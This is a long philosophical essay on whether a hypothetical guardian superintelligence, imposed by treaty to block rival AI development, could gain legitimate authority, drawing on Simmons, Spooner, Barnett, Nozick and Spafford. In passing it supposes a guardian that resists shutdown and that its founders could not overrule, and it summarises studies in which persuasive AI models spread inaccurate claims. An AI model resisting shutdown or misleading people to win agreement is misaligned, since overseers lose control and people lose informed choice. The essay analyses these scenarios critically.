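A guardian could easily leave a holdout alone if she runs a bakery, but a holdout who programs AI is a harder case. She would say that she is only declining to take part, and the guardian would say that her next model might destroy its ability to protect everyone else. Kant thought that people outside a shared legal order threaten their neighbors just by living near them. Simmons replies that someone who openly refuses to join but respects other people's rights is a fairly minor threat and easy to counter. That is plausible for a person with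 a rifle but much less so for a person with a data center. The threat the programmer poses may be a good reason to watch her, but it doesn't mean she has consented. A ban on rivals that covered only people who had accepted it would be nearly worthless, since those most eager to build a rival would vote no.

### Public buy-in

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Tens of thousands more have signed since. A guardian AI would be a superintelligence, so the prohibition would apply to it too.

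The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, also polled 2,000 American adults. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64 percent into 34 percent who would accept superhuman AI once it is safe and 30 percent who would never accept it.

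The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), uses "buy-in" and "consent" almost interchangeably. It criticizes companies for going ahead without "broad public consent". In it, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, says that no developer has been asking humanity whether this is acceptable and that the institute did, although the institute had asked only 2,000 Americans.

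Polls of buy-in across a population measure approval, not consent. If engineers proved that a guardian was safe and 70 percent of the public came to support it, that would probably count as strong buy-in. But the 30 percent who had said "never" would not have consented, and neither would the supporters, who only told a pollster that they liked the idea. Buy-in might also fall the following month after an unfavorable news story, whereas consent would still stand.

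Buy-in is still worth asking for. If most people oppose a guardian, that is some evidence that it's a bad idea, or at least that its founders have explained it badly. The statement sensibly makes buy-in a condition for lifting a ban, but it does not say that a popular superintelligence would have a right to anyone's obedience.

### Changing one's mind

A person who signs a mortgage can't withdraw her consent once she has the house, but a patient can stop treatment and a client can dismiss her lawyer. The guardian's founders would have to decide which kind of consent their arrangement resembled.

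Theories that treat a ruler as an agent or trustee would class a guardian AI with a lawyer acting for a client. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that legislatures can delegate power to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. Rost's model of a superintelligence with limited authority therefore includes regular votes on whether to renew that authority. One of his precedents is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate appointed in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. Rost thinks the system worked partly because a dictator lived among people who could punish him for staying on, a threat that a guardian AI would not face.

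Neyman's guardian is closer to the mortgage. The major powers must all agree to start it, and they must all agree again to stop it. In consent theory, requiring unanimity protects people who don't want a ruler, but Neyman's rule lets a single major power keep the guardian in place even if all the others want to stop it.

One good reason to make withdrawal difficult is that a country planning an invasion would leave first if it could leave whenever it liked. A fixed term would be a compromise, in which the guardian's authority might lapse after thirty years unless the world voted to renew it. Every generation would then get a vote, although the minority in each would still live under a guardian it had rejected. The end of a term could also be very dangerous, because several countries might race to build a replacement. And the guardian would have to be willing to go, since, as Rost notes, a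 formal power to override a ruler is of little use to people who could not exercise it in practice.

### The simulated panel

Neyman suggests simulating a panel only to settle what the guardian's instructions mean. This raises no special difficulty for the governments that sign the treaty, because they would have agreed to the method, just as two companies can agree in advance to accept an arbitrator's decision. It becomes a problem if the simulation has to stand in for people who never agreed to anything.

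The guardian AI might try to predict what those people would have said if asked, but a correct prediction is not an agreement, just as the bank's forecast of a loan was not. Even a perfect simulation of the programmer could consent only for itself.

Alternatively, the simulation could consult improved versions of people who are better informed and more rational than the originals. This is hypothetical consent, which Simmons counts as a natural duty account and of which Rawls gave the best-known modern version. Suppose that a panel of ideally rational people accepts the limit on training runs. They presumably accept it because it prevents disasters at a small cost and treats everyone alike. Those are good reasons for the programmer too, and they would be equally good if nobody had run the simulation. If the panel had no good reasons, its approval would be worthless. The panel is therefore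 a way of measuring how good the guardian is, and any duty the programmer has comes from what it measures. (The same suspicion hangs over David Estlund's "normative consent", which binds people who would be wrong to refuse.)

The measurement also depends on who chooses the panelists and decides how far to correct their opinions. Neyman's alternative, a bargain weighted by power, would give the programmer's country almost no say. Rawls would object to such a bargain, because he asks what people would accept as free and equal citizens.

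Contractualists, who defend hypothetical agreement, have a serious reply to Simmons. Thomas Nagel accepts that nobody can make living under a political system voluntary. He thinks a system can still have some of the value of a voluntary one if everyone under it could accept it, more or less as they are, provided that they are reasonable and willing to moderate their demands. A guardian that kept the world safe by ruining one small country would fail this test despite its good overall results, because the people of that country could reasonably reject it. Under the same test, nobody could block a fair arrangement out of spite or to get a better deal. The reply is particularly strong for a guardian AI, because any system that could do the job would have to cover people who refuse it. Requiring everyone's actual consent would therefore rule out every possible guardian, however fairly it would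 treat people.

Simmons answers that contractualists who really valued choice would try to give people more of it, for example through different classes of citizenship, help with emigration and a formal decision about whether to join. Few have shown much interest in such measures. He also thinks they build their conclusion into the word "reasonable". For Rawls, reasonable people are ready to agree on shared political terms, so someone who would rather stay out of the arrangement counts as unreasonable from the start. A panel of people who are reasonable in this sense would therefore exclude the programmer.

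Simmons agrees with the contractualists that it matters a great deal whether reasonable people could accept an institution, especially when deciding whether it should exist. But he denies that this settles what the institution may demand of a particular person. He also suspects that Rawls, who doubted that ordinary citizens have political obligations, meant by legitimacy only a permission to use force. If so, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The panel's approval might show that the guardian may cut the electricity to the programmer's data center, without showing that the programmer has a duty to stop a harmless run when the guardian tells her to.

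Even the permission depends on reasons that people can follow. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could understand even with full access to it. A guardian could explain to anyone why it stops people from releasing a plague. But if it reported that a billion simulated people had accepted a particular limit on training runs after long debate, the programmer would have to trust the report.

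### Consent to a better persuader

Instead of simulating agreement, the founders could have an AI system explain the proposal to each person and ask for a signature. This would look like traditional express consent, but the system would probably be much better at arguing than the people it was talking to.

AI systems already change people's minds in short conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. The conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination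 of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up with one model, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month.

The models were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with factual claims, but those claims became less accurate as persuasiveness rose. On average, about 16 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with nearly 30 percent in the most persuasive setups. The false claims may have been a side effect, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than a group that included elite debaters with cash prizes and time to prepare.

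Signing something is an action, though, and depends on more than opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a chat about something neutral, a conversation with the persuading AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies, raising the share by 16.2 points. The most effective, at 23.7 points, was a mixture that could also use emotion, anticipated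 regret and small escalating commitments.

The participants were paid to talk to the AI, and signing a petition takes little effort, so the effects might be smaller for a decision as serious as accepting a ruler. Much of the increase also came from people who already supported the cause. Still, a system tasked with collecting as many signatures as possible would have some reason to use techniques other than informing people.

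Simmons's objection to loyalty produced by indoctrination also applies to signatures. He gives the example of a brainwashed political prisoner who comes to feel exactly the obligations his tormentors insisted he had. The prisoner's feelings are sincere, but they give his captors no authority. On Simmons's view, consent can be foolish and still bind, but it has to be free and informed.

Persuasion is not wrong in itself. If a surgeon persuades a frightened patient to have an operation by telling her the truth about it, her consent is valid. But if the surgeon could just as easily have persuaded her to refuse, her agreement would show very little about her own judgment. Patients usually have some protection against this because they can ask another surgeon. The programmer could ask another AI system, but the guardian prevents anyone from building a comparably powerful one that is not aligned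 to it, so she would have to consult a much weaker system or one aligned to the guardian.

The founders could reduce the problem by holding the vote before the guardian exists and giving its opponents AI systems as good as their own. They could also make their case in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so a fixed text that everyone could read and criticize would probably put less pressure on people while still telling them what they were agreeing to. These precautions would work best for the first generation. Later generations would have to decide when the guardian was already running and no independent system could match it in an argument.

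## Can a founding document bind people who never signed it?

A treaty that created a guardian AI would give it written rules, which could stay in force long after all the treaty's signers had died. Americans already live under such a document, the US Constitution. Lysander Spooner, a Massachusetts lawyer and abolitionist, argued after the Civil War that it had no authority over any of them.

Spooner made his case in *No Treason*, three pamphlets published between 1867 and 1870. The title refers to the charge that Southerners had committed treason by seceding. Spooner hated slavery, but he begins by treating treason as a separate question that would have the same answer if free states had seceded. People can only betray a government they owe loyalty to, and he thought they owed it loyalty only if they had agreed to give it.

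### Spooner's argument

The fullest version is in Spooner's *No Treason, Vol. VI* (1870), subtitled *The Constitution of No Authority*. The argument has five main steps.

1. A constitution can have authority only as a contract, and a contract binds only the people who make it. Nobody ever signed the US Constitution in a way that made them a party to it. Spooner says that no court would accept such a paper as proof of a five-dollar debt.

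2. The people who agreed to it could not bind their descendants. The preamble mentions securing liberty for "ourselves and our posterity", but a man who plants a tree for himself and his posterity does not mean to force his grandchildren to eat the fruit. By 1870 everyone who had formally consented was dead.

3. Voting does not show that anyone has agreed since. Spooner estimated that only about one American in nine usually voted, and those who did may have been defending themselves. Someone who cannot escape a government, and sees other people using the ballot to control him, may use it to protect himself. A man forced into a battle may likewise shoot at the enemy without having chosen the war.

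4. Paying taxes does not show agreement either, because people pay under threat. Spooner compares the government to a highwayman who demands "Your money, or your life", and thinks the highwayman behaves better. He doesn't claim to be protecting his victim, and he goes away once he has the money.

5. Officials cannot name the people they claim to act for. Because voters use a secret ballot, a member of Congress cannot identify a single person who appointed him. Spooner concludes that an agent who can't show that he has any principals, meaning people on whose behalf he acts, doesn't have any.

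### How much depends on the contract

The lack of signatures matters only if a constitution has to be a contract. Barnett (2003), in *Constitutional Legitimacy*, points out that the US Constitution places duties on officials and, apart from its ban on slavery, none on private citizens. In this respect it is like a supermarket's staff handbook, which shoppers aren't expected to sign. Whether shoppers have to do what the staff tell them is a separate question, and so is whether citizens have to obey the laws that officials make. If citizens do have such a duty, it might come from something other than a contract. Spooner asserts that it couldn't, but he doesn't show this.

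Spooner's legal standard is also stricter than ordinary morality. Someone who borrows money on a handshake owes it, even if the lender could never prove the loan in court. A missing signature makes consent hard to prove, but people can consent without signing anything.

The claim about descendants is right about contracts, but people can inherit other kinds of duties. A woman who inherits a house may have to let her neighbor walk across the garden because her grandfather granted a right of way. But her grandfather owned the garden, and she could have refused the house. The guardian's founders would not own the programmer's computers, and the programmer's grandchildren could not refuse to be born under the guardian's rule.

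The argument about voting holds whether or not the Constitution is a contract. It challenges anyone who thinks elections show consent, and Barnett extends it by going through a voter's options. If her candidate wins, people say she consented to the laws he makes. If he loses, they say she accepted the contest, and if she stays at home, they say she had her chance. Barnett concludes that none of these is consent, because the voter had no way to refuse. People can avoid a game's rules by not playing, but someone who stays out of an election gets the same laws as everyone else. This difference counts against a possible reply that voters accept the laws as players accept the rules of a game.

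The same reasoning would apply if the guardian let people vote on its policies. If the programmer voted to raise the limit on training runs, she might only be trying to get a little more room to work.

Spooner goes too far, though, when he concludes that the Constitution legally has no supporters. Some voters surely do accept it, although we can't tell from the ballots which ones.

His comparison with the highwayman has a similar limit. It shows that paying a compulsory tax is not evidence of consent, and likewise the guardian could not treat the programmer's payment of an inspection bill as her agreement to be inspected. But it does not show that taxation is robbery. A debtor may pay only because a court threatens to seize his car, but the court is not robbing him if he owes the money. Whether the government is more like the court or the highwayman depends on whether it had a right to the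 money.

Spooner's complaint about the secret ballot is the weakest part of his case. A bank teller acts for thousands of shareholders without knowing their names, although the bank has a list of them. Secrecy also protects voters from intimidation. If people had to vote openly under a government as violent as the one Spooner describes, their votes would be even less free, and he has already argued that unfree votes don't prove consent. He could instead ask for a public list of people who accept the constitution, while keeping the ballot secret in elections. He does invite the constitution's supporters to sign it, apply it to each other, and leave everyone else in peace.

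### Barnett's reply

Barnett, a law professor, agrees with Spooner that neither voting nor the founders' consent binds people today. But he thinks a law can bind people who never agreed to it if it is necessary to protect other people's rights and does not violate the rights of the people it restricts.

Barnett argues that a law doesn't require a person's consent if it takes away nothing she has a right to. If the law is also necessary to protect other people's rights, she has to obey it for the same reason she has to respect those rights. He considers a constitution legitimate when its procedures give good assurance that the laws made under it meet both conditions. He says a wide right to vote, the separation of powers and judicial review help provide that assurance. Above a minimum, legitimacy is a matter of degree, so better procedures give the laws a stronger presumption in their favor.

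Even a good lawmaking procedure will sometimes produce an unjust law. Barnett thinks such a law still binds people until somebody establishes that it is unjust. Liberty Matters' *Consent, Legitimacy, and Risk* (2016) notes that, on this view, someone might have a duty to obey an unjust law because the procedure behind it is usually reliable.

Barnett's theory allows a government to do less when people have not consented to it. Barnett's parents live in Leisure World, a private community where nobody under 55 may buy a home and residents need a permit to extend their houses. They agreed to these rules when they bought their home, and could move across the street if they disliked them. A legislature without that kind of agreement can restrict people only to protect rights, unless someone finds a further justification. On this view, the same limit would apply to a guardian AI that most people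 never accepted.

Barnett doesn't discuss AI, but his example of the US Post Office is close to the guardian's ban on rivals. He says that the Post Office may set its own prices and hours, but that Congress has to show that punishing competitors is both necessary and proper. Spooner started a private mail company in 1844 and wrote a pamphlet against the laws that forbade it. A rival mail company mostly threatened the Post Office's revenue, whereas a rival superintelligence might threaten everyone's life, so the guardian could probably justify some ban more easily than Congress could. A ban wide enough to stop the programmer's harmless run would be harder to justify.

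### What Spooner could answer

Spooner could say that Barnett has only found a duty to respect other people's rights, and that everyone had this duty before there was a constitution. A law against robbery may be useful, but people had a duty not to rob anyone before it was passed.

Under Barnett's presumption, someone who knows nothing about a law except that a good procedure produced it has a reason to obey it. The programmer can't prove that her model is safe, so if the guardian's rules came from a good enough procedure, she might have a duty to stop even though her run is harmless. Spooner would not grant that much. But the presumption resembles the reason she would have for listening to a very reliable safety inspector, and it disappears if she can show that the rule is unjust in her case.

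The outcome then depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Barnett favors a "presumption of liberty", under which the government must justify its restrictions to a court. Under the same rule, the guardian would have to show an independent judge that the limit on training runs is no stricter than necessary. If the programmer instead had to prove that her model was safe, she would always lose, because she can't prove it.

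Spooner could also object that procedures give little assurance when the people who run them are unaccountable. He notes that the Constitution protects members of Congress from being questioned outside Congress about their speeches and debates, which he reads as covering their votes too. He concludes that they have absolute power, and that replacing them every few years only lets people choose new masters.

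This exaggerates the power of Congress, since judges can strike down its laws and voters can remove its members. It would describe a guardian AI much more accurately. Many of Barnett's safeguards work by letting one institution check another, but by design no other institution could overrule the guardian. A court could rule for the programmer, but the ruling would take effect only if the guardian chose to comply.

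Spooner asks why legislators would care about their oaths when nobody can punish them for breaking them. The guardian's defenders might reply that if engineers could prove the guardian would always follow its written rules, the threat of punishment would be unnecessary. Such a proof would be a stronger assurance than any oath, but it would only show that the guardian follows the rules. Barnett also requires some assurance that the rules are just, and a guardian that perfectly enforced an unjust rule would be worse than one that sometimes failed to enforce it.

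### Whose agent is the guardian?

Spooner thinks an agent must be under his principal's control. If I give a man power over my property and can neither direct him nor hold him responsible, I have given him the property, even if I call him my agent. The principal is also responsible for what the agent does. If I send someone to collect a debt and he breaks the debtor's window while acting within my instructions, the debtor can seek compensation from me.

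The guardian in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* does better than Congress in one respect, because everyone could read the names of the governments that founded it. Spooner would still reject a treaty between those governments, since he thought governments had no authority to represent their peoples. He compared such treaties to one between the Man in the Moon and the king of the Pleiades. Even if the governments can sign for themselves, they may not be able to control the guardian they have created.

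The major powers could dismiss this guardian only by acting together, like business partners who need a unanimous vote to fire their manager. As long as that procedure works, it is reasonable to call the guardian their joint agent. If the guardian gained the power to ignore their unanimous decision, on Spooner's view they would have made it their master, even if it always chose to comply.

The guardian would not be the programmer's agent, because she can neither instruct it nor dismiss it. If it wrongly wrecked her data center, Spooner would hold its founders responsible for the damage. They could agree in advance to pay compensation and let an independent court decide her claim. Spooner also thought that officials who are nobody's agents are personally responsible for what they do, like any other trespasser. But an AI system might have no money to pay her and might not be something a court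 can sensibly punish, so if the guardian were nobody's agent, she could have nobody to sue.

### The constitutions of today's AI systems

No guardian AI has a founding document yet, but some companies publish documents describing how their AI systems should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), whose lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith. It also credits three other people by name, several Claude models and many other contributors. Anthropic calls it the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and says it intends to revise it as its understanding improves.

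OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organized around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Only ten weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* had announced another update, with clearer principles on how models should interact with teenagers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. However, OpenAI could also make large changes on its own.

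Neither document is a contract with the public. In a talk at Yale Law School, published as *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) warned that the word "constitution" can mislead. He thinks the more important use of such a document is in creating and grading training data, and that it may be better understood as a guide to raising a model than as a law for the model to follow. Spooner's complaint that nobody signed the document would therefore miss the purpose of both Claude's constitution and the supermarket's staff handbook. Someone who dislikes Claude's constitution can switch to a different chatbot even more easily than a resident can move out of Leisure World.

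A guardian's constitution might also be a guide to raising an AI, but the programmer could not switch to another guardian. Anyone able to amend the document could in effect change the law for the whole world. If one company kept that power, its staff could lower the limit on training runs in an ordinary update.

*Claude's Constitution* uses the word "principals" for people whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They include the developers who build on Anthropic's platform and the people who use their products. Claude should also consider the interests of third parties, who are not its principals. A guardian built on this pattern might treat the programmer as a third party. It would consider how much stopping her run would hurt her, but she would have no standing to tell it to leave her alone.

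Askell and colleagues also ask Claude, during the current period of AI development, to put human oversight ahead of its broader ethical judgment. Claude should not undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" when they act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop. A guardian that resists being shut down seems to do the opposite. It could still be compatible with this request if the founders, acting together, were the only humans who counted as appropriately sanctioned. But then most people on Earth could not tell the guardian to stop, and they would want to know who had decided that.

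### Drafting with the public

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "help shape". In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tried a direct way of doing this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. Researchers turned the widely supported ones into a constitution, and Anthropic trained a test model on it.

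In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that a constitution written by a company lacks legitimacy partly because it does not come from a political community. He proposes that citizens help write the constitution and that special courts develop it by deciding particular cases.

Spooner would say that both approaches only add more authors. The Americans in the experiment said which principles they preferred, but they didn't agree to obey anything, and nobody had appointed them to speak for everyone else. Even if the programmer helped draft the guardian's rules, she might, like Spooner's voter, be trying to make something she can't escape a little less bad.

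Barnett's theory gives more support to public drafting. He denies that a popular vote on a constitution binds the people who lose it, but thinks a vote may still be a good idea because it makes the constitution more likely to have the qualities that do make it legitimate. People who will live under a rule often notice problems that its drafters miss. The programmer could tell the drafters that their limit covers many harmless runs, and the drafters could raise it or let her appeal to an independent court. The guardian would then have a somewhat better claim to her obedience, even if she voted against the final text.

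That improvement could fade as AI changes and the rules go out of date. *Who Authorizes the Authorizers*, published by the Texas Law Review, argues that a legitimate constitution must leave people a meaningful way to use their power to remake it. Neyman's amendment rule would require every major power to consent to any change, so even if citizens wrote the guardian's entire first constitution, their grandchildren could not change it without that consent.

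## If a guardian AI does its job well, does it have a right to rule?

Suppose the guardian has been running for thirty years. No country has invaded another, nobody has released an engineered plague, and the guardian has made few mistakes. Many people would say it has earned the right to rule, whatever was wrong with the treaty that created it.

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons complains that philosophers now use the same arguments to show that a state is good and to show that it has a right to rule. He thinks these are separate questions, and that a state can be very good and still have no right to rule.

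### What a good record can prove

People ask for a justification when they expect an objection. Simmons distinguishes the objection that something else would be better from the objection that the arrangement does wrong, however bad the alternatives are. Moral theories differ on how much a defender has to answer. A utilitarian who wants the best possible result must rule out every better option, while a Kantian may be satisfied if nobody's rights are violated.

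To justify the state to an anarchist who says that no state is acceptable, a defender has to describe at least one kind of state that could really exist, is morally acceptable on balance, and is better than every feasible way of living without a state. It would be hopeless to argue that every state is acceptable. Hobbes apparently thought any government was better than none, but Simmons sides with Locke, who would rather have no government than a cruel tyrant whom nobody can challenge. It is also too easy to show only that a state is better than the worst alternative, such as the English Civil War.

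The guardian's defenders could argue in the same way. They would have to defend only a guardian that engineers could build, not every possible one. But showing that this guardian is better than an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would not be enough if a treaty enforced by human inspectors would work just as well. After thirty peaceful years they would have a lot of evidence, so suppose they win this argument completely.

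They still have to show that the guardian is legitimate, which is Simmons's word for having authority. Because authority is a right over particular people, he looks for its source in the state's history with each of them. A benevolent dictatorship might treat its population very well and still have no history with anyone that gives it authority over them.

Simmons finds the same division in Locke, who gives general reasons for preferring limited government to no government without mentioning anyone's actual consent. Simmons reads these as reasons why people might sensibly agree to such a government, not as a substitute for their agreement.

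### A minimal state imposed by force

A defender of a guardian AI's right to rule could appeal to Nozick, who argued that a minimal, or night-watchman, state could arise where there was no government, without anyone planning it or violating anyone's rights. Simmons points out that this story is hypothetical, so it may show that a minimal state can be innocent, but not that any actual state is.

Nozick has a separate account of legitimacy, in which everyone shares a right to punish wrongdoers. People who hire an agency to protect them let it exercise their share of that right. If enough people in a territory do this, the agency has a greater entitlement to punish than anyone else there and becomes the legitimate state.

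In a footnote, Simmons imagines a minimal state imposed entirely by force. It protects everyone and redistributes nothing, so it is the kind of state that Nozick defends. But it has few or no willing clients, so hardly anyone has given it a share of the right to punish. It would therefore have a monopoly on force only in practice, with "no greater right to enforce justice than would some group of its subjects".

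This fits the guardian very well in countries that never signed the treaty. In the programmer's country, it would have no more right to keep the peace than a group of her neighbors has. They may stop a murderer, but they may not tell everyone else to leave murderers to them.

The guardian could strengthen its claim by winning clients. Nozick does not require everyone to be a client, so the 90 percent who voted for the guardian in a world referendum might give it a greater entitlement to punish than any rival has. Simmons would still deny that it had authority over the programmer if she voted no. Even on Nozick's account, the guardian would gain only a right to punish wrongdoing, and its defenders would still have to show that her harmless run wrongs somebody.

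### Can good treatment add up to authority?

The distinction may seem artificial. A state is just because of how it treats people, so its good qualities seem to consist of its relationships with them. If the guardian has kept the programmer alive for thirty years, that is surely part of its history with the programmer.

Simmons replies that a state can be good on balance while treating some people badly and doing nothing for others. He mentions the residents of violent inner-city districts and of remote areas that their government largely ignores. Even if a state benefited everybody, treating someone well does not normally bring a right to direct her. A man who clears the snow from his neighbor's path every morning cannot start telling her when to leave for work. (Whether she owes him something out of fairness is a different question.)

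Simmons admits that states do things no business can, such as suppressing violence and getting large numbers of people to coordinate. But he thinks a state, like a bus company, gains no right over unwilling people by being useful to willing ones. Whalen, in *Does Justification of Political Authority Entail Political Legitimacy?*, rejects such comparisons because the relationship between citizen and state is unlike any other. A guardian AI's relationship with the people it governs would be even more unusual. But a relationship can be unique without including a right to rule, and Simmons thinks followers of Hegel, who also hold that the state is special, tend to assume what they need to prove.

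He does think that a state's good qualities matter morally, though he describes two views of how much. On the view he prefers, these qualities give everyone a reason not to undermine the state and usually a reason to support it. The same reason applies to good states everywhere, so people might have more reason to send money to a needier one abroad than to pay taxes at home. On a stricter view, people may not undermine a good institution but need not do anything for it, just as they need not buy insurance from a company merely because it is efficient, charitable and cheap.

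The two views would differ if the guardian asked the programmer to help with its work, for example by sharing her research on detecting hidden training runs. On the first view, the guardian's usefulness is probably a reason to help. On the second, she needs another reason, such as a duty to particular people who would otherwise be harmed. Neither view implies that she has a duty to obey the guardian.

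### Kant's argument for joining

Kant tried to answer both questions with one argument. In his view, everyone has a right to freedom, and many people have provisional claims to property even without a government. But nobody can securely enjoy these rights until everyone lives under common laws. Since one person's rights create duties for others, everyone has a duty to leave the state of nature and accept those laws. The need for a state therefore both justifies it and obliges each person to obey the one she lives in.

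Simmons thinks this leaves out several steps. Someone might fully respect other people's rights as an outsider, so a duty to respect those rights doesn't establish a duty to join a political society. Even if she had a duty to join one, it wouldn't follow that she had a duty to obey the particular society that claims authority over her.

A Kantian could say that everyone has to contribute to other people's security in the most efficient way, which is through a state. Simmons answers that others can demand only a fair share of help, and that obeying the local law may not be the best way to give it. He cites the American pilots who went to China and England to resist Japanese and German aggression. Someone in a stable country might also do more good by quietly helping the poor than by paying her taxes.

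He adds that a state can solve the problems it exists to solve without everyone taking part. It could ask less of people who don't want to belong, give them fewer benefits, and still protect its willing members.

This last reply is much weaker against a guardian AI, which could exempt unwilling people from its taxes but not from its ban on rivals.

Simmons's theory leaves some room for this. He accepts that people must obey a state if joining it is the only way they can carry out another moral duty. The programmer has a duty not to expose everyone else to a serious risk of catastrophe. If the guardian alone could tell dangerous training runs from safe ones, following its limit might be the only way for her to fulfill that duty. But her duty to obey would cover only dangerous training. It would also depend on the guardian's ability to tell the runs apart, not on how well the last thirty years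 have gone, and it would disappear if an independent test could show that her run was safe.

### Living with a guardian that has no authority

Anarchists usually have a picture of how people could live well without government, but Simmons (2000), in *Philosophical Anarchism*, concentrates mostly on criticizing the state. He believes no existing state is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its subjects. But he doesn't conclude that people should bring their governments down. A summary of the theory from De Anza College quotes him as saying that the reasons against disrupting some illegitimate states outweigh any right or obligation to oppose them.

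Simmons thinks all illegitimate states do wrong by seizing a monopoly on force, but some are hopelessly evil and others are decent and deserve support, so he asks people to decide case by case.

The same goes for what a state does on a particular occasion. Simmons thinks that even the Third Reich was justified in punishing rapists, though it had no right to rule and should not have existed. Anyone may restrain a rapist, so a government may too. A guardian with no authority over anyone could likewise be right to destroy a virus before a terrorist releases it.

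Disobedience needs a similar case-by-case judgment. Simmons says that people are not always justified in exercising their rights, and someone with no duty to obey may still be wrong to disobey. Suppose the programmer's run is harmless, but a hundred other developers will copy her if she gets away with it, and some of their runs will be harmful. She then has a strong reason to stop, but only because others would copy her, so she loses that reason if nobody will ever find out. If she had a duty to obey, she would have to stop even then.

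### An anarchist case for tolerating the guardian

Political anarchists want to abolish the state, and they might oppose a guardian AI even more strongly. In *A State-Tolerant Anarchism*, Spafford (2023) argues that anarchists should give up the general demand for abolition. To defend that demand, they need a definition of a state under which every state is unjust merely because it exists, and under which bodies such as the US government count as states. Spafford examines twelve definitions and finds that none meets both requirements.

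For a guardian AI, the definition of a state that matters most is a group that tries to prevent all violence it has not authorized, as far as it sensibly can. Other definitions are too narrow or too broad. For example, if a state must have a monopoly on violence, there are no states, because every country has gangs. Defining a state as a group that regulates people without their consent would include an anarchist who breaks up a fight.

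Spafford imagines a large armed group that does this but authorizes every use of force that an anarchist would consider permissible, including proportionate self-defense, and whose own members never do anything impermissible. The group is a state by this definition, but it is hard to see what an anarchist could object to. Spafford thinks any definition of the state faces this kind of problem. If the definition depends on how a group is organized, a group could always meet it and still behave perfectly. If it depends on unjust acts, the demand to abolish the state only means that people should stop acting unjustly.

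He concludes that anarchists should treat states as they treat individuals, resisting their particular wrongs but not resisting them while they act justly. On this view, the guardian could be tolerable without any special status, but it would have to behave like the armed group. That is harder than it sounds, because a perfectly behaved guardian would let the programmer's run go ahead if the run is permissible. A wide safety margin that stops harmless runs would be acceptable only if private people could also impose such a margin on each other.

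Spafford leaves one argument for abolition open. Suppose a certain amount of power does in fact lead any group to violate people's rights. If people have a duty to prevent those violations, they have a duty to stop any group from becoming that powerful. He considers the argument valid but thinks its factual premise would be very difficult to establish. On a weaker version, people should get rid of structures that make violations more likely.

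A guardian AI would be more powerful than any state, so the argument applies to it at least as well. The guardian's defenders could reply that the evidence comes from human rulers, who are vain and afraid of losing office, whereas engineers can choose an AI system's goals. That is a fair answer if alignment is solved, although people would still decide which goals to give it. But the guardian would resist being abolished, so anyone persuaded by the argument would have to act before it was switched on, without waiting for evidence of how it ruled.

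### Can an illegitimate ruler enforce its rules?

Philosophical anarchists say that the state is illegitimate but may sometimes enforce its laws. Wendt (2020), in *Against Philosophical Anarchism*, thinks they cannot consistently hold both claims. As Spafford explains the argument, an illegitimate state has no permission to enforce its laws, so it has a duty not to. But if enforcement is justified, the state has no such duty. The anarchist must therefore either admit that the state is legitimate or say that it should stop enforcing the law, which comes close to abolishing the state.

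Spafford replies with a case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A hiker breaks into a stranger's cabin to avoid freezing to death. She is justified, but she has still infringed the owner's rights, which is why she owes him an apology and the cost of the window. Similarly, a state can be justified in doing something that it has a duty not to do. This holds even if the state should not be there at all. A trespasser who sees an assault may stop it, even though she can do so only because she is trespassing.

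If the guardian is like the hiker, it should pay the programmer for the training time she loses. A ruler with authority over her might owe her nothing for a lawful order. So whether the guardian has authority makes a practical difference to her, even if it would cut her power either way.

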